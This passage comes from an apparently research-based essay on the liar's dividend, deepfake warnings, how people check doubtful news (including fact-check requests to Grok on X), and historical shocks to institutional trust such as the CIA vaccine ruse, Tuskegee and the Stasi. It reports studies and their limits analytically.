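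One of the five experiments compared falsely claiming fakery with other replies to a written scandal. The false claim worked better than apologizing by 0.10 standard deviations, but better than a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Politicians could deny things long before AI, so much of the liar's dividend may be the ordinary benefit of denial. The researchers also acknowledge that plain denials may work better than they used to because everyone now knows that fakes exist.

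It is also uncertain whether the lie works by changing what people believe. In three experiments, it had no clear effect on whether participants believed the scandal. The last one asked more directly whether the politician had really said the words, and the lie reduced belief from 44% to about 35%. Some people may support a politician who fights back whether or not they accept the story.

The German experiment, which Grohmann and colleagues ran at the University of Würzburg in early 2024, used only video. After exclusions, it had 182 participants, who were mostly students and had an average age of 30. They watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians, Dade Phelan or Robin Comey, slurring their words, and the researchers told them that the politician was allegedly drunk. Half the participants then read a statement in which the politician called the clip a deepfake, while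 the other half read an apology.

Participants rated the politician's leadership on a scale from 1 to 7. Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, while Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The average gap is about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage over an apology in the American text experiment.

| Where and when | Evidence | Reply that the fakery claim competed with | Gain from claiming fakery, in standard deviations |
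|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2021–2022 | Text | Silence | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| US, 2021–2022 | Video | Silence | No clear gain in three tests, 0.14 in the fourth |
| US, 2021 | Text | Apology | 0.10 |
| US, 2021 | Text | Plain denial | 0.06, possibly chance |
| Germany, 2024 | Video | Apology | About 1.0 |

The German and American experiments tested different things, so the German result doesn't refute the American one, although it appears to. A politician who apologizes for slurring through a speech has in effect admitted to drinking at work, which should itself lower a leadership rating. The German experiment had no group that saw the clip without a reply, so it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing.

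Grohmann and colleagues' analysis suggests that the penalty for confessing explains the larger part of the 1.22-point gap in leadership ratings. They estimated that the belief that the clip was fake accounted for 0.20 points, or about a sixth. That estimate is rough because it relies on a single question about whether someone had manipulated the video, but the experiment does not show that the other five sixths of the gap came from fooling anyone.

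Other differences could have widened the gap. Drunkenness bears more directly on leadership than an offensive remark does on a vote. The Germans didn't know the politicians and had no stake in them, whereas the American participants in the earlier experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar. Grohmann and colleagues argue that people are slower to disbelieve what they have seen before.

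In the German data, viewers rated the video itself on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated," 4 "undecided" and 7 "technically manipulated." Viewers of Phelan's clip averaged 5.21 after the deepfake claim and 4.09 after the apology, so on average they were undecided about a genuine recording even after the person in it had admitted that it was real. This clip may have been unusually easy to doubt, because slurred speech can sound like slowed-down audio (Comey's clip averaged 3.32 after the apology). Still, Rini worried that recordings would stop correcting false testimony, and these viewers gave a recording less weight than Rini would want.

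If the resident had only read a newspaper story about the envelope at the mayor's dinner, the mayor would probably gain by calling the story fake. If a video were circulating, the American experiments suggest that this denial would be much less likely to help, but they were run before anyone could make convincing AI video. Repeating them now, with a group that sees the politician stay silent, would do more to settle whether such denials work than another comparison with apologies.

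In one American experiment, the politician's claim of fakery produced a small gain in support, of 0.08 standard deviations. The gain disappeared among participants who read a fact-check rejecting the claim.

Both teams also tested whether the lie damaged trust in the media, as the third link of the prediction requires. Compared with silence, the lie made no clear difference in any of the four American experiments that tested this. Trust was slightly lower after the lie than after an apology, by 0.12 standard deviations, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press was right. The German experiment found no effect. Germans who thought the clip was fake tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and their distrust may have come first. All these experiments measured reactions to a single lie. Hearing hundreds over several years could do more harm,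 which experiments of this kind can't measure.

### Warnings and indiscriminate doubt

If the lie becomes more plausible as people learn about deepfakes, public warnings about AI could help liars. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning on 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group watched the same tools make art, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then saw four genuine news items and four AI-made fakes, each with a headline and a picture, and judged whether each event had happened.

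To separate skill from suspicion, the researchers used signal detection theory. Its measure of skill, d′, compares how often a person accepts genuine items with how often the same person accepts false ones:

d′ = z(share of genuine items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Someone who accepts genuine and fake items equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. The average in the experiment was 0.15. A person who accepted 53% of the genuine items and 47% of the fakes would get that score, so participants did barely better than chance.

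The warning did not meaningfully improve scores, which were 0.14 in the warned group and 0.12 in the group that saw no video. The warned group called more items fake, and the increase was similar for genuine and false items. The odds of a "fake" answer rose by 16%. If half of the answers were "fake" without the warning, that increase would bring the share to about 54%.

Because most news is true, a four-point shift toward disbelief can make people reject many more true stories than false ones. Suppose a resident reads 95 true stories and 5 false ones. If the warning makes the resident reject an extra 4% of each, they would reject 3.8 more true stories and 0.2 more false ones, or 19 more true stories for every additional false one.

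The finding is only suggestive, because a separate test of the groups' general tendency to answer "fake" found no significant difference between them. Suspicion rose less among viewers of the art video, and that rise could have been due to chance, but these viewers did not clearly differ from the warned group. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the harm came from the talk of disinformation or from seeing what AI can do. Many viewers of the disinformation video wrote that they felt scared.

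Participants who said they were unfamiliar with generative AI were more likely to call news fake than those who knew about it, with odds a third higher. This complicates the idea that awareness of AI makes people more doubtful. Perhaps experience with the tools is reassuring, or perhaps people who avoid new technology are also more suspicious of online news. If the first explanation is right, some of the suspicion that warnings cause could fade as the technology becomes more familiar.

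The video gave people no tips for spotting fakes, so it tested the effect of a warning rather than training. Training seems to do somewhat better. Tulin and colleagues cite work by Guess and colleagues (2020) in which people became better at telling genuine news from fake, but only because their belief in both fell and their belief in fake news fell further. They also cite a meta-analysis by Pfänder and Altay (2025), which found that people are already better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true. This implies that the average reader would gain more from learning which sources to believe than from learning to be more suspicious.

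That would favor established publishers more than decentralized checking. But Tulin and colleagues recorded only what people thought of headlines. An experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung instead tracked what people read once they had begun to doubt.

### How people decide that a recording is fake

The near-chance score in the Canadian experiment doesn't measure how well people tell real from fake in daily life. The researchers chose the eight items after a trial run, partly to avoid fakes that almost everybody would recognize. They also removed most of the context that readers normally use, such as who published the story. On the other hand, the pictures came from a 2023 image generator, and its successors make fewer mistakes.

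Participants also had to judge whether an event had happened, which is different from judging whether AI made the picture. A person who follows the news could answer correctly without looking at the image. Judging whether an event happened is the more useful skill for most purposes, and better image generators do not directly weaken it.

People who do look closely tend to react to visible or audible faults. *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how viewers respond to distorted and synthetic video, and finds that both ordinary distortions and the flaws left by deepfake software can make a video less credible. Judging videos by their faults works only while the software leaves flaws, and it also leads viewers to doubt poor recordings that are genuine. Dim, shaky phone footage of a real event might look less believable than a polished fake.

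Viewers may not notice that their strategy has stopped working. Grohmann and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Köbis and colleagues whose title states the finding that people cannot detect deepfakes but think they can. This overconfidence weakens the fourth link of the prediction, because someone who is sure they can spot a fake has no reason to look for a checker.

Outside the laboratory, politics may matter more than faults in the picture or sound when people judge whether a recording is fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines how people responded to a fake recording from Sudan's civil war. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted audio that supposedly caught General al-Burhan, the head of the army, ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. People who responded generally and rightly distrusted the post, but few seem to have done so by listening for signs of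 AI. Distrust of the source made up 37% of the reasons in the study's breakdown, and support for the general or the army another 15%. One person accused Gould of backing the army's enemies.

Others thought the recording was real but rejected Gould's account of it and gave it a context that suited their politics. This fits what Simon, Altay and Mercier argue, that demand for misinformation matters more than the quality of the fake. So a surge of distrust in a fake is poor evidence that the public has become more careful. Al-Burhan's supporters were right that this recording was fake, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine one.

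## Where do people turn when they doubt what they see?

In early 2025, readers of Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest newspaper apart from the tabloids, took a quiz in which they saw three pairs of pictures and had to say whether AI had generated the left one, the right one, both or neither. They answered 28% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing, and only about one reader in forty got all three right. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, used the quiz to make readers doubt their ability to recognize AI-generated pictures. They then tracked how often these readers came back to the newspaper and whether they kept paying for it.

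### What doubt did to a newspaper's readers

A random half of the 17,199 participants took the picture quiz. The control group saw only real pictures, had to say which country each picture came from, and got 88% right. Both groups spent about four minutes on the task, so the comparison removes any effect of simply taking a quiz on the newspaper's website, but not the effect of doing badly on it. Within the control group, readers who found the geography questions hard behaved much like the rest, which is reassuring, although those readers may have differed in other ways.

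The picture quiz made people more worried that anyone can now easily create realistic disinformation. On a scale from 0 to 6 for how problematic this is, their average rating was 0.22 points (0.31 standard deviations) higher than the control group's. The control group already averaged 5.5, so there was little room for a larger increase.

Trust fell slightly for all six outlets and platforms in the survey, including Süddeutsche Zeitung, the newspaper that had set the quiz, which went from 2.91 to about 2.89 out of 3. Campante, Durante and colleagues put the fall at 0.1 standard deviations in a 2025 working paper and at 0.05 in their July 2026 slides. Both figures can be right. Trust in a typical outlet fell by 0.05 or 0.06 standard deviations, but average trust across all six varies less from reader to reader, so a similar fall is about 0.09 standard deviations of that average.

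The readers' behavior changed in the opposite direction. The researchers matched about 6,000 participants to their browsing records. In the three days after the quiz, those who took the picture version visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more often than the control group. The average reader made 4.7 visits a day, so this was one extra visit for every three readers over the three days. After the fifth day, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

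They also kept their subscriptions longer. After five months, about 4.1% of the control group had canceled, compared with about 2.9% of those who took the picture quiz. The quiz group's rate was nearly a third lower, but the difference amounts to fewer than 40 people, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these extra subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, which employs one of the four researchers.

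Oddly, the gap in subscriptions kept widening for months after the extra visits had stopped. Perhaps readers came to value having the newspaper available in case they needed it, without reading it more. But the quiz did not change how much they said they would pay, which weakens that explanation slightly.

### Why demand can rise while trust falls

The theory behind the experiment assumes that readers want accurate reports. Every outlet has some noise, which is how widely its reports scatter around the truth (their variance). AI exposes every outlet to the same added noise, D, but a trustworthy outlet can catch some of the fakes before it publishes, so its noise rises by only a × D, where a is between 0 and 1.

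Suppose a good newspaper starts with noise of 1 and a rival with noise of 2. AI adds D = 4, and the newspaper lets a quarter of it through (a = 0.25):

Newspaper: 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2

Rival: 2 + 4 = 6

The newspaper and its rival are both less reliable now, so a sensible reader trusts both less. But the rival used to be twice as noisy as the newspaper and is now three times as noisy. If readers divide their attention in proportion to accuracy (one divided by the noise), the newspaper's share rises from 67% to 75%.

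This works only if the newspaper filters well. With a = 0.75, its noise would rise to 4 and its share of attention would fall to 60%. Under this rule for dividing attention, the newspaper gains only if a is smaller than the ratio of its original noise to its rival's, which is one half here. A newspaper that started with a tenth of its rival's noise would have to keep out more than 90% of the new noise to gain, so letting a few fakes through may hurt the best outlets most.

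The experiment did not measure how well Süddeutsche Zeitung filters out fakes. The quiz persuaded readers that D is large, and they apparently assumed that their newspaper would cope. They might stop assuming this if it published a few prominent fakes.

Campante and colleagues also consider the case where outlets can choose how much to spend on filtering and what to charge. In that case, better outlets invest more, raise their prices and gain market power. Doubt then leads readers to give established publishers more of their attention and money, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of decentralized verification predict.

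### Would it work on anyone else?

About 94% of the participants already subscribed to the newspaper, and nearly all of them trusted it. Even in this group, the extra visits came from heavy readers, who averaged 11.5 visits a day and made about 0.26 more. Light readers, who averaged one visit every three days, made no more than before. The experiment shows that doubt can send people back to a source they already use and trust, but it provides very little evidence about people who have no such source.

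The change in mood may not last either. A separate survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no effect of the treatment on concern about misinformation or on trust. The survey could hardly have detected a rise in trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung, because trust in the newspaper averaged 2.997 out of 3. A single quiz is also a mild treatment compared with seeing fakes every week. Repeated exposure could sustain people's concern or make them used to fakes.

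Campante and colleagues have since run a larger trial, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, which they registered in September 2025. They planned to split about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One would get an email with an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, another would get an unrelated story, and the third would get nothing. The registry lists the trial as completed in October 2025, but the July 2026 slides include no results from it. The results should show whether the effect holds for video and whether any email from the newspaper would have had the same effect, though only for subscribers.

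Some other evidence suggests that doubt can favor established media. In two experiments in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, reading news coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print news. Most such coverage explicitly blames social media. The German quiz didn't include such blame, which may be why trust in newspapers fell along with trust in everything else.

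### Whom people say they would ask

The best evidence on the wider public comes from a survey in the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2025 Digital News Report* (2025). People in 48 markets said where they would turn if they suspected that something important in the online news was false, and they could choose several sources. The most common choice was a news outlet they trust (38%), followed by official sources such as government websites (35%), search engines (33%), fact-checkers (25%) and social media (14%). According to Press Gazette (2025), 9% chose AI chatbots.

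Search engines and social media mostly lead to other sources, so the survey also asked what people would look for there. Official sources came first on both, according to the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*. Including people who would look for traditional news outlets on these platforms raises the share relying on publishers from 38% to 43%, still a minority.

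The most popular answers are institutions run by editors or ministers. Very little of this is decentralized verification, though some people mentioned Wikipedia and comments from other users, which come closest.

Younger people seem to check doubtful information against more kinds of sources, rather than switching from one kind to another. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the report, notes that respondents under 35 were about as likely as older ones to name a trusted news outlet, but more likely to add social media, other users' comments and chatbots.

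The outlet people name depends heavily on the country. In Britain the BBC leads by a wide margin, and in Denmark the public broadcaster, DR, leads. In the United States the most common answers are CNN and Fox News, and respondents mostly choose the one that matches their politics. If a video of a mayor taking a bribe split an American city along party lines, residents could all check it with an outlet they trust and still end up more divided.

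People who distrust news in general are less likely to turn to it when in doubt. About half of respondents in Denmark, Finland and Sweden would consult a news outlet, while fewer would in France, Italy and Spain, where trust is lower. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) cites research finding that skeptics of the mainstream media turn to alternative news channels. The German experiment, in which trust fell and visits rose, seems to conflict with this, but the quiz barely changed readers' trust in their own newspaper and greatly increased their concern about everything else. Demand for established news could rise if people doubt what they see online, but fall if they doubt the publishers.

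All these answers describe intentions. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check. Requests to chatbots on social media are better evidence in this respect, because they record what people did.

### Asking Grok

On X, anyone can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, under a post to ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, this question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X introduced the feature in March 2025. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand counted fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant that also answers on X, in *@Grok Is This True?*. Their latest total, given in *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), is 1,555,275 English-language requests from February to September 2025, or roughly 200,000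 a month.

Few people made a habit of asking Grok to verify claims during its first three months on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analyzed 169,137 exchanges in many languages from that period and found that 17.8% were requests for verification. About 77% of users invoked Grok only once for any purpose. The median reply got 44 views, so most answers reached few people besides the person who asked.

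Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts in January and February 2026. The median response time was 59 seconds. Of the posts Grok judged true or false, it rated 51.4% true. When mixed verdicts and refusals are included, 40% were rated true and 38% false. These are Grok's own verdicts, but in a sample, Perplexity's verdicts matched 84% of the "true" ones and 80% of the "false" ones. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, people who seek verification doubt true posts about as often as false ones, and a checker that only debunks false posts would leave about half of those doubts unanswered.

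Fear of synthetic media does not seem to drive most of this demand. About 90% of the answered requests concerned whether a claim was true, and only 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic. The real share is probably higher than 5%, because the researchers collected requests with phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this," so they would have missed people who asked only "is this AI?" Even so, people on X asked many questions that they could have asked before generative AI existed. Asking the assistant takes little effort, which may explain the growth in checking just as well as any loss of trust does.

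### How good are the answers?

Renault and colleagues compared the assistants with professional fact-checkers. In an earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?*, which used 100 posts, Grok agreed with a human checker 54.5% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 64.0%. Wack and Warren report the newest figures, from 188 posts, in which Grok agreed with a human checker about as often as the humans agreed with each other (57.9% and 59.3%).

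Professionals disagree on four posts out of ten, so many of the posts must be hard to rate, and Grok's agreement with one person can't show how often Grok is wrong. Choosing another assistant doesn't solve the problem either. Grok and Perplexity gave matching ratings 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated a post true and the other rated it false.

Chatbots have had mixed results in tests with known answers. In January, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on 10 false claims and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described a joint test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, and judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The models may have improved in those seven months,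 but the two tests also used different claims and methods.

Breaking news is harder, because little reliable reporting exists when people most want an answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes Grok's difficulties in June 2025, when AI-made footage of strikes circulated alongside old war videos. Newer models will recognize more of the recycled footage, but they also depend on someone first finding out what happened.

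Chatbots depend on the institutions they might seem to replace. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims already rated by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization. The models did better with curated evidence. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, questioned several chatbots before and after publishing its own articles. After publication, Grok and one version of Google's Gemini used the charity's work to answer correctly about some fake pictures of Earth, but two other versions of Gemini were still wrong. If fewer people paid for original reporting because a chatbot had already summarized it, the chatbot would eventually have less to check against.

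### Who controls the answer?

Elon Musk's companies build Grok and run X, so he controls both the fact-checking tool and the platform where people use it. He also decides who gets an answer. Wack and Warren note that X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

Users can check some of Grok's answers, since it replies in public and sometimes cites its evidence. But only 30% of the replies in Wack and Warren's data named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without citing anything.

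Americans who ask Grok for fact-checks are more often Republicans, and those who ask Perplexity are more often Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from these assistants made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check. Knowing that Perplexity had written it had no such effect. Republicans and Democrats could end up accepting fact-checks from different chatbots, much as they trust different news channels, such as Fox News and CNN.

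Some of this growth may come at the expense of checking by volunteers. Indicator reports that activity on Community Notes fell after Grok's launch.

### How institutions could limit what they accept

Organizations that accept material from the public also have to decide what to believe, and they can respond by accepting less. For example, a website where scientists share papers before peer review might limit each scientist to a few papers a month if AI doubled submissions and moderators could no longer read them all.

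Such a limit would ration the moderators' time by capping each person's submissions, but it would not establish whether a paper is right. It would work only if the site could tell people apart, since somebody with several accounts could post more. A group of co-authors could also post more by taking turns to submit.

This would be a centralized response. The managers would set and apply the rule, and a scientist who objected could post the paper elsewhere but would lose the site's audience. It could happen without any loss of public trust, as long as submissions had become easy to produce but were still hard to check. An organization that already controls access can restrict it in a day, whereas a decentralized alternative would need many people to agree on a new system and move to it.

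### People who stop looking

Some people neither check suspicious stories themselves nor turn to a new source to check for them. In the 2025 survey, 13% of respondents did not know how they would verify a suspicious story, and the share was 29% among the fifth who could not place themselves politically. People with little formal education were also less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers. Informal sources, such as a friend or other users' comments, were almost the only ones that kept their appeal for these groups.

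Many people are following the news less. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) finds that 42% of respondents sometimes or often avoid it, up from 29% in 2017. Since 2021, the share who are very or extremely interested in news has fallen from 59% to 46%. The share of casual users, who typically see news about once a week and have little interest in it, has grown from 16% to 25%.

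This resembles the "reality apathy" that Ovadya predicted, but the survey does not show that fakes caused it. Overall, news avoidance did not change between 2025 and 2026, although concern about false news rose by four points. People can also tire of true news. Two of the largest increases in avoidance were in Norway and Denmark, and the Reuters Institute connects them with the crisis over Greenland and, in Norway, with heavy coverage of royal scandals.

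Others keep using sources they doubt. Only 22% of respondents trust news on social media, yet the share who get news only from social media and video networks has doubled since 2020, to 12%. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok say they see news there while doing something else. Checking a story would mean leaving the app, and most of what they see is probably not important enough to them to do that.

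AI tools have so far mainly reached people who, like the heavy readers in the German experiment, already follow the news closely. About 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means for journalism* (2026) finds that a third of these users, or about 3% of all respondents, ask a chatbot to assess how reliable a source is. The Reuters Institute classes 38% of chatbot news users as "news lovers," its most engaged group, compared with 22% of respondents overall. A better checking tool would help these users, but it would do little for people who have stopped asking whether the news is true.

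## How did earlier information shocks change trust in institutions?

An information shock is a sudden change in what people can learn, or in how easily others can fake information, that makes them change whom they trust. Generative AI is the latest. Earlier shocks such as wartime propaganda, medical scandals, secret police and mobile internet all gave people reasons to doubt institutions, and researchers have had time to study their effects.

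### Revealing shocks and forging shocks

A revealing shock exposes misconduct. For example, a leaked memo might show that the city newspaper buried stories for its biggest advertiser. A forging shock only makes faking easier. If anyone can now produce a convincing video of the mayor, the newspaper is as honest as it was last year, but residents have less evidence to go on.

Both can lower trust, so a survey may not distinguish them. One test is whether trust falls most where institutions have behaved worst. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) used the spread of 3G, the mobile networks that brought broadband to phones, to run such a test. It matched 3G coverage in 2,232 regions of 116 countries with 840,537 people's answers to the Gallup World Poll between 2008 and 2017. Regions got coverage at different times, so the study could compare changes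 in opinion between them. Companies might build networks first where opinion was already shifting, so the study also used data on lightning. Frequent strikes make networks more expensive to run and slow their spread, but have no obvious effect on what people think of their government.

Guriev and colleagues found that, on average, approval of government fell as mobile internet access grew. This happened only where the internet was uncensored, and the fall was larger where governments censored the traditional media, which had left people with more to find out. In the few countries with the least corruption, approval rose. They also found that the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies, raised perceptions of corruption in regions with 3G coverage.

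People seem to have been learning mostly about real corruption, since approval rose in the least corrupt countries, which would be hard to explain if lies had driven the result. But there are only a few such countries, and they differ from the rest in many other ways. The difference between censored and uncensored countries could come from either truth or lies, because an uncensored internet spreads both and censors block both.

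### How distrust reaches people who did nothing wrong

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. A Pakistani doctor working for the agency, Shakil Afridi, ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover, using health workers who did not know its purpose. US forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian exposed the ruse in July. The Pakistani Taliban had long said that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilize Muslims. The ruse gave them a real case of a vaccinator working for spies, and one of their religious edicts cited Afridi by name.

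*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measures the damage with a survey covering 18,795 children. It compares children born after the disclosure with children whose parents had probably decided about vaccination before it, then checks whether the change was larger in districts where a coalition of Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election. This difference-in-differences method removes the effect of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage. The study counts children as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw proof on their vaccination card.

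Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts with strong Islamist support (the 90th percentile) relative to those with weak support (the 10th). For polio, each standard-deviation increase in Islamist support lowered the share of children with a first dose by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42%. The same increase was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, which nearly doubled the average. Where Islamist support was low, vaccination hardly changed. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the two researchers' summary for the Cato Institute puts the decline per standard deviation at 9% to 13%, and their working paper at 12% to 20%.

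The number of vaccination drives did not change more in one kind of district than in the other, so the likely cause is that parents refused. Their distrust also went beyond vaccines. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult formal health workers, even those who had taken no part in the ruse, and more likely to see spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists.

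Why would a true story about spying make people believe a false one about sterilization? Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann explain it with a model of Bayesian updating, and invented numbers can show the idea. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance that a local preacher has reliable knowledge of vaccination campaigns. A reliable preacher would be right about the spying 90% of the time, and an unreliable one would be right by luck 10% of the time. Once the spying turns out to be real, the chance that the preacher is reliable becomes:

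(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The parent now has much more reason to listen when the same preacher says the vaccine sterilizes girls. Polio vaccination fell by about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits this account.

News of the ruse might have done little harm if no one had exploited it. Pakistan's mainstream media covered it widely but generally supported vaccines, and vaccination fell more in districts where fewer people used or trusted those media. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the survey of media habits took place in 2013, after the scandal, which may have changed those habits.

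The best-known American case is the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor Black men in Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. It withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, reasoned that the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study would matter most to people who resembled the victims and lived near them. They therefore simultaneously compared Black men with white men or Black women, the years before the disclosure with the years after, and places near Tuskegee with places far away. For each standard deviation of proximity, older Black men's contacts with doctors outside hospitals fell by about 1.3 a year relative to white men and 1.0 relative to Black women, a drop of 20% to 30% from the earlier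 level. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the 1980 gap between Black and white men.

In *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, the economist Robert Kaestner finds it plausible that the Tuskegee study created mistrust. But he concludes that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that there is no credible evidence of higher mortality.

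The original paper has some weak points. Alsan and Wanamaker repeated the analysis as if the scandal had happened elsewhere, and the effect was larger for Tuskegee than for 92% to 98% of the other places. At the lower figure, about one place in twelve would show an effect at least as large by chance. They also left Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the main analysis because distance from Tuskegee did not seem to work as a measure there. Their direct evidence of mistrust comes from a 1998 survey, which can't show whether mistrust rose in 1972. The drop in doctor visits is easier to accept than the estimate of lost years of life because it takes fewer steps to infer, but it depends on the same comparisons.

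Black women near Tuskegee heard the same news, yet the gap between their death rate from chronic disease and white women's kept narrowing after 1972, if anything slightly faster than elsewhere. Alsan and Wanamaker suggest that people had to identify with the victims before the news changed their behavior.

For *The legacy of Tuskegee and trust in medical care*, Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005) surveyed 277 African American and 101 white adults in Baltimore. The two groups knew about the same amount about the Tuskegee study, and knowing about it did not predict mistrust of medical care. A survey of one city three decades later can't rule out an effect on trust in Alabama in the 1970s. But it does support the critics in NPR's *Stop Blaming Tuskegee, Critics Say*, who think unequal treatment today explains Black Americans' distrust better than Tuskegee does. If they are right, an apology for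 the Tuskegee study would not restore much trust, but better treatment might.

### A year or a generation

In Pakistan, trust began to recover quickly. The effect was smaller among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators started working with religious leaders and carrying religious books and videos that endorsed vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think this outreach may explain the smaller effect, but they did not test it. If so, health officials regained parents' trust with the help of religious leaders whom parents already believed.

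England had a slower recovery after 1998, when The Lancet, a medical journal, published an article linking autism to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Official figures show that coverage among two-year-olds fell from 92% in 1995–96 to 80% in 2003–04, then climbed back to 92% by 2012–13, though it has since slipped again. The Lancet retracted the article in 2010, and another journal, the BMJ, called it fraudulent a year later. The case shows that people can react to false evidence for years and then largely return to the institution they had doubted, here the national health service, which offered the same vaccine throughout. However, one fraudulent article is different from a technology that lets everybody fake evidence.

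Distrust lasted much longer in East Germany, where the Stasi, the secret police, recruited ordinary people to inform on their colleagues, neighbors and friends. The Stasi's regional offices recruited informers at different rates, so two neighboring counties on opposite sides of an administrative border could be similar in most ways but have very different numbers of spies. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) combines a comparison of such counties with an instrumental variables analysis to try to separate the effect of spying from whatever made the Stasi watch some places more closely.

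Lichter and colleagues found that after reunification in 1990, people in areas the East German secret police had spied on more heavily had persistently lower trust in institutions and one another. These areas also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The secret police had disappeared with the state that ran it, so much of this distrust was directed at institutions that had never employed the informers.

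This case is an imperfect example of an information shock because Lichter and colleagues compared how much spying took place, not how much people later learned about it. Years of guarding one's speech at work may affect people more deeply than reading about a scandal in the newspaper. The case may still be the best available guide to what fake identities could do, since an informer was in effect a fake friend, and nobody could tell which friends were real.

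These examples suggest that distrust fades faster if the misconduct was brief and someone credible responds to it, but three cases can't establish a rule. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann note that studies of medical abuse have found effects lasting for generations, while an experiment in Pakistan found that people trusted public services more after hearing good news about them. The race gap in COVID vaccination could fit either view. The lead author says in the University of Georgia's *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* that the gap was clearest when the vaccines had just arrived. Old mistrust may have delayed some people's decision without determining it, although unequal access to vaccines could produce a similar pattern.

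### When the scandal was the faking

Of the five cases, First World War propaganda is closest to what people fear from AI, because the misconduct later exposed was fabrication. Allied newspapers and officials publicized reports of German atrocities. Many were true, and the historians John Horne and Alan Kramer count about 6,500 Belgian and French civilians killed by German troops in 1914. Others were invented, such as the 1917 story that Germans boiled down their own dead soldiers for fat. The British government publicly accepted Germany's denial of that story in 1925, and in 1928 the politician Arthur Ponsonby published *Falsehood in War-Time*, a popular collection of such stories.

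When reports that Germany was murdering Europe's Jews reached the Allies in 1942, some people remembered the earlier lies. Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, compared accounts of gas chambers with the corpse story in August 1943. Earlier that year, three weeks after the Allied governments jointly condemned the extermination, Gallup asked Americans about reports that two million Jews had been killed. Only 47% thought the reports were true, and 29% called them a rumor. By November 1944, 76% believed that Germans had murdered many people in concentration camps, though that question didn't give a death toll, which made the claim easier to accept.

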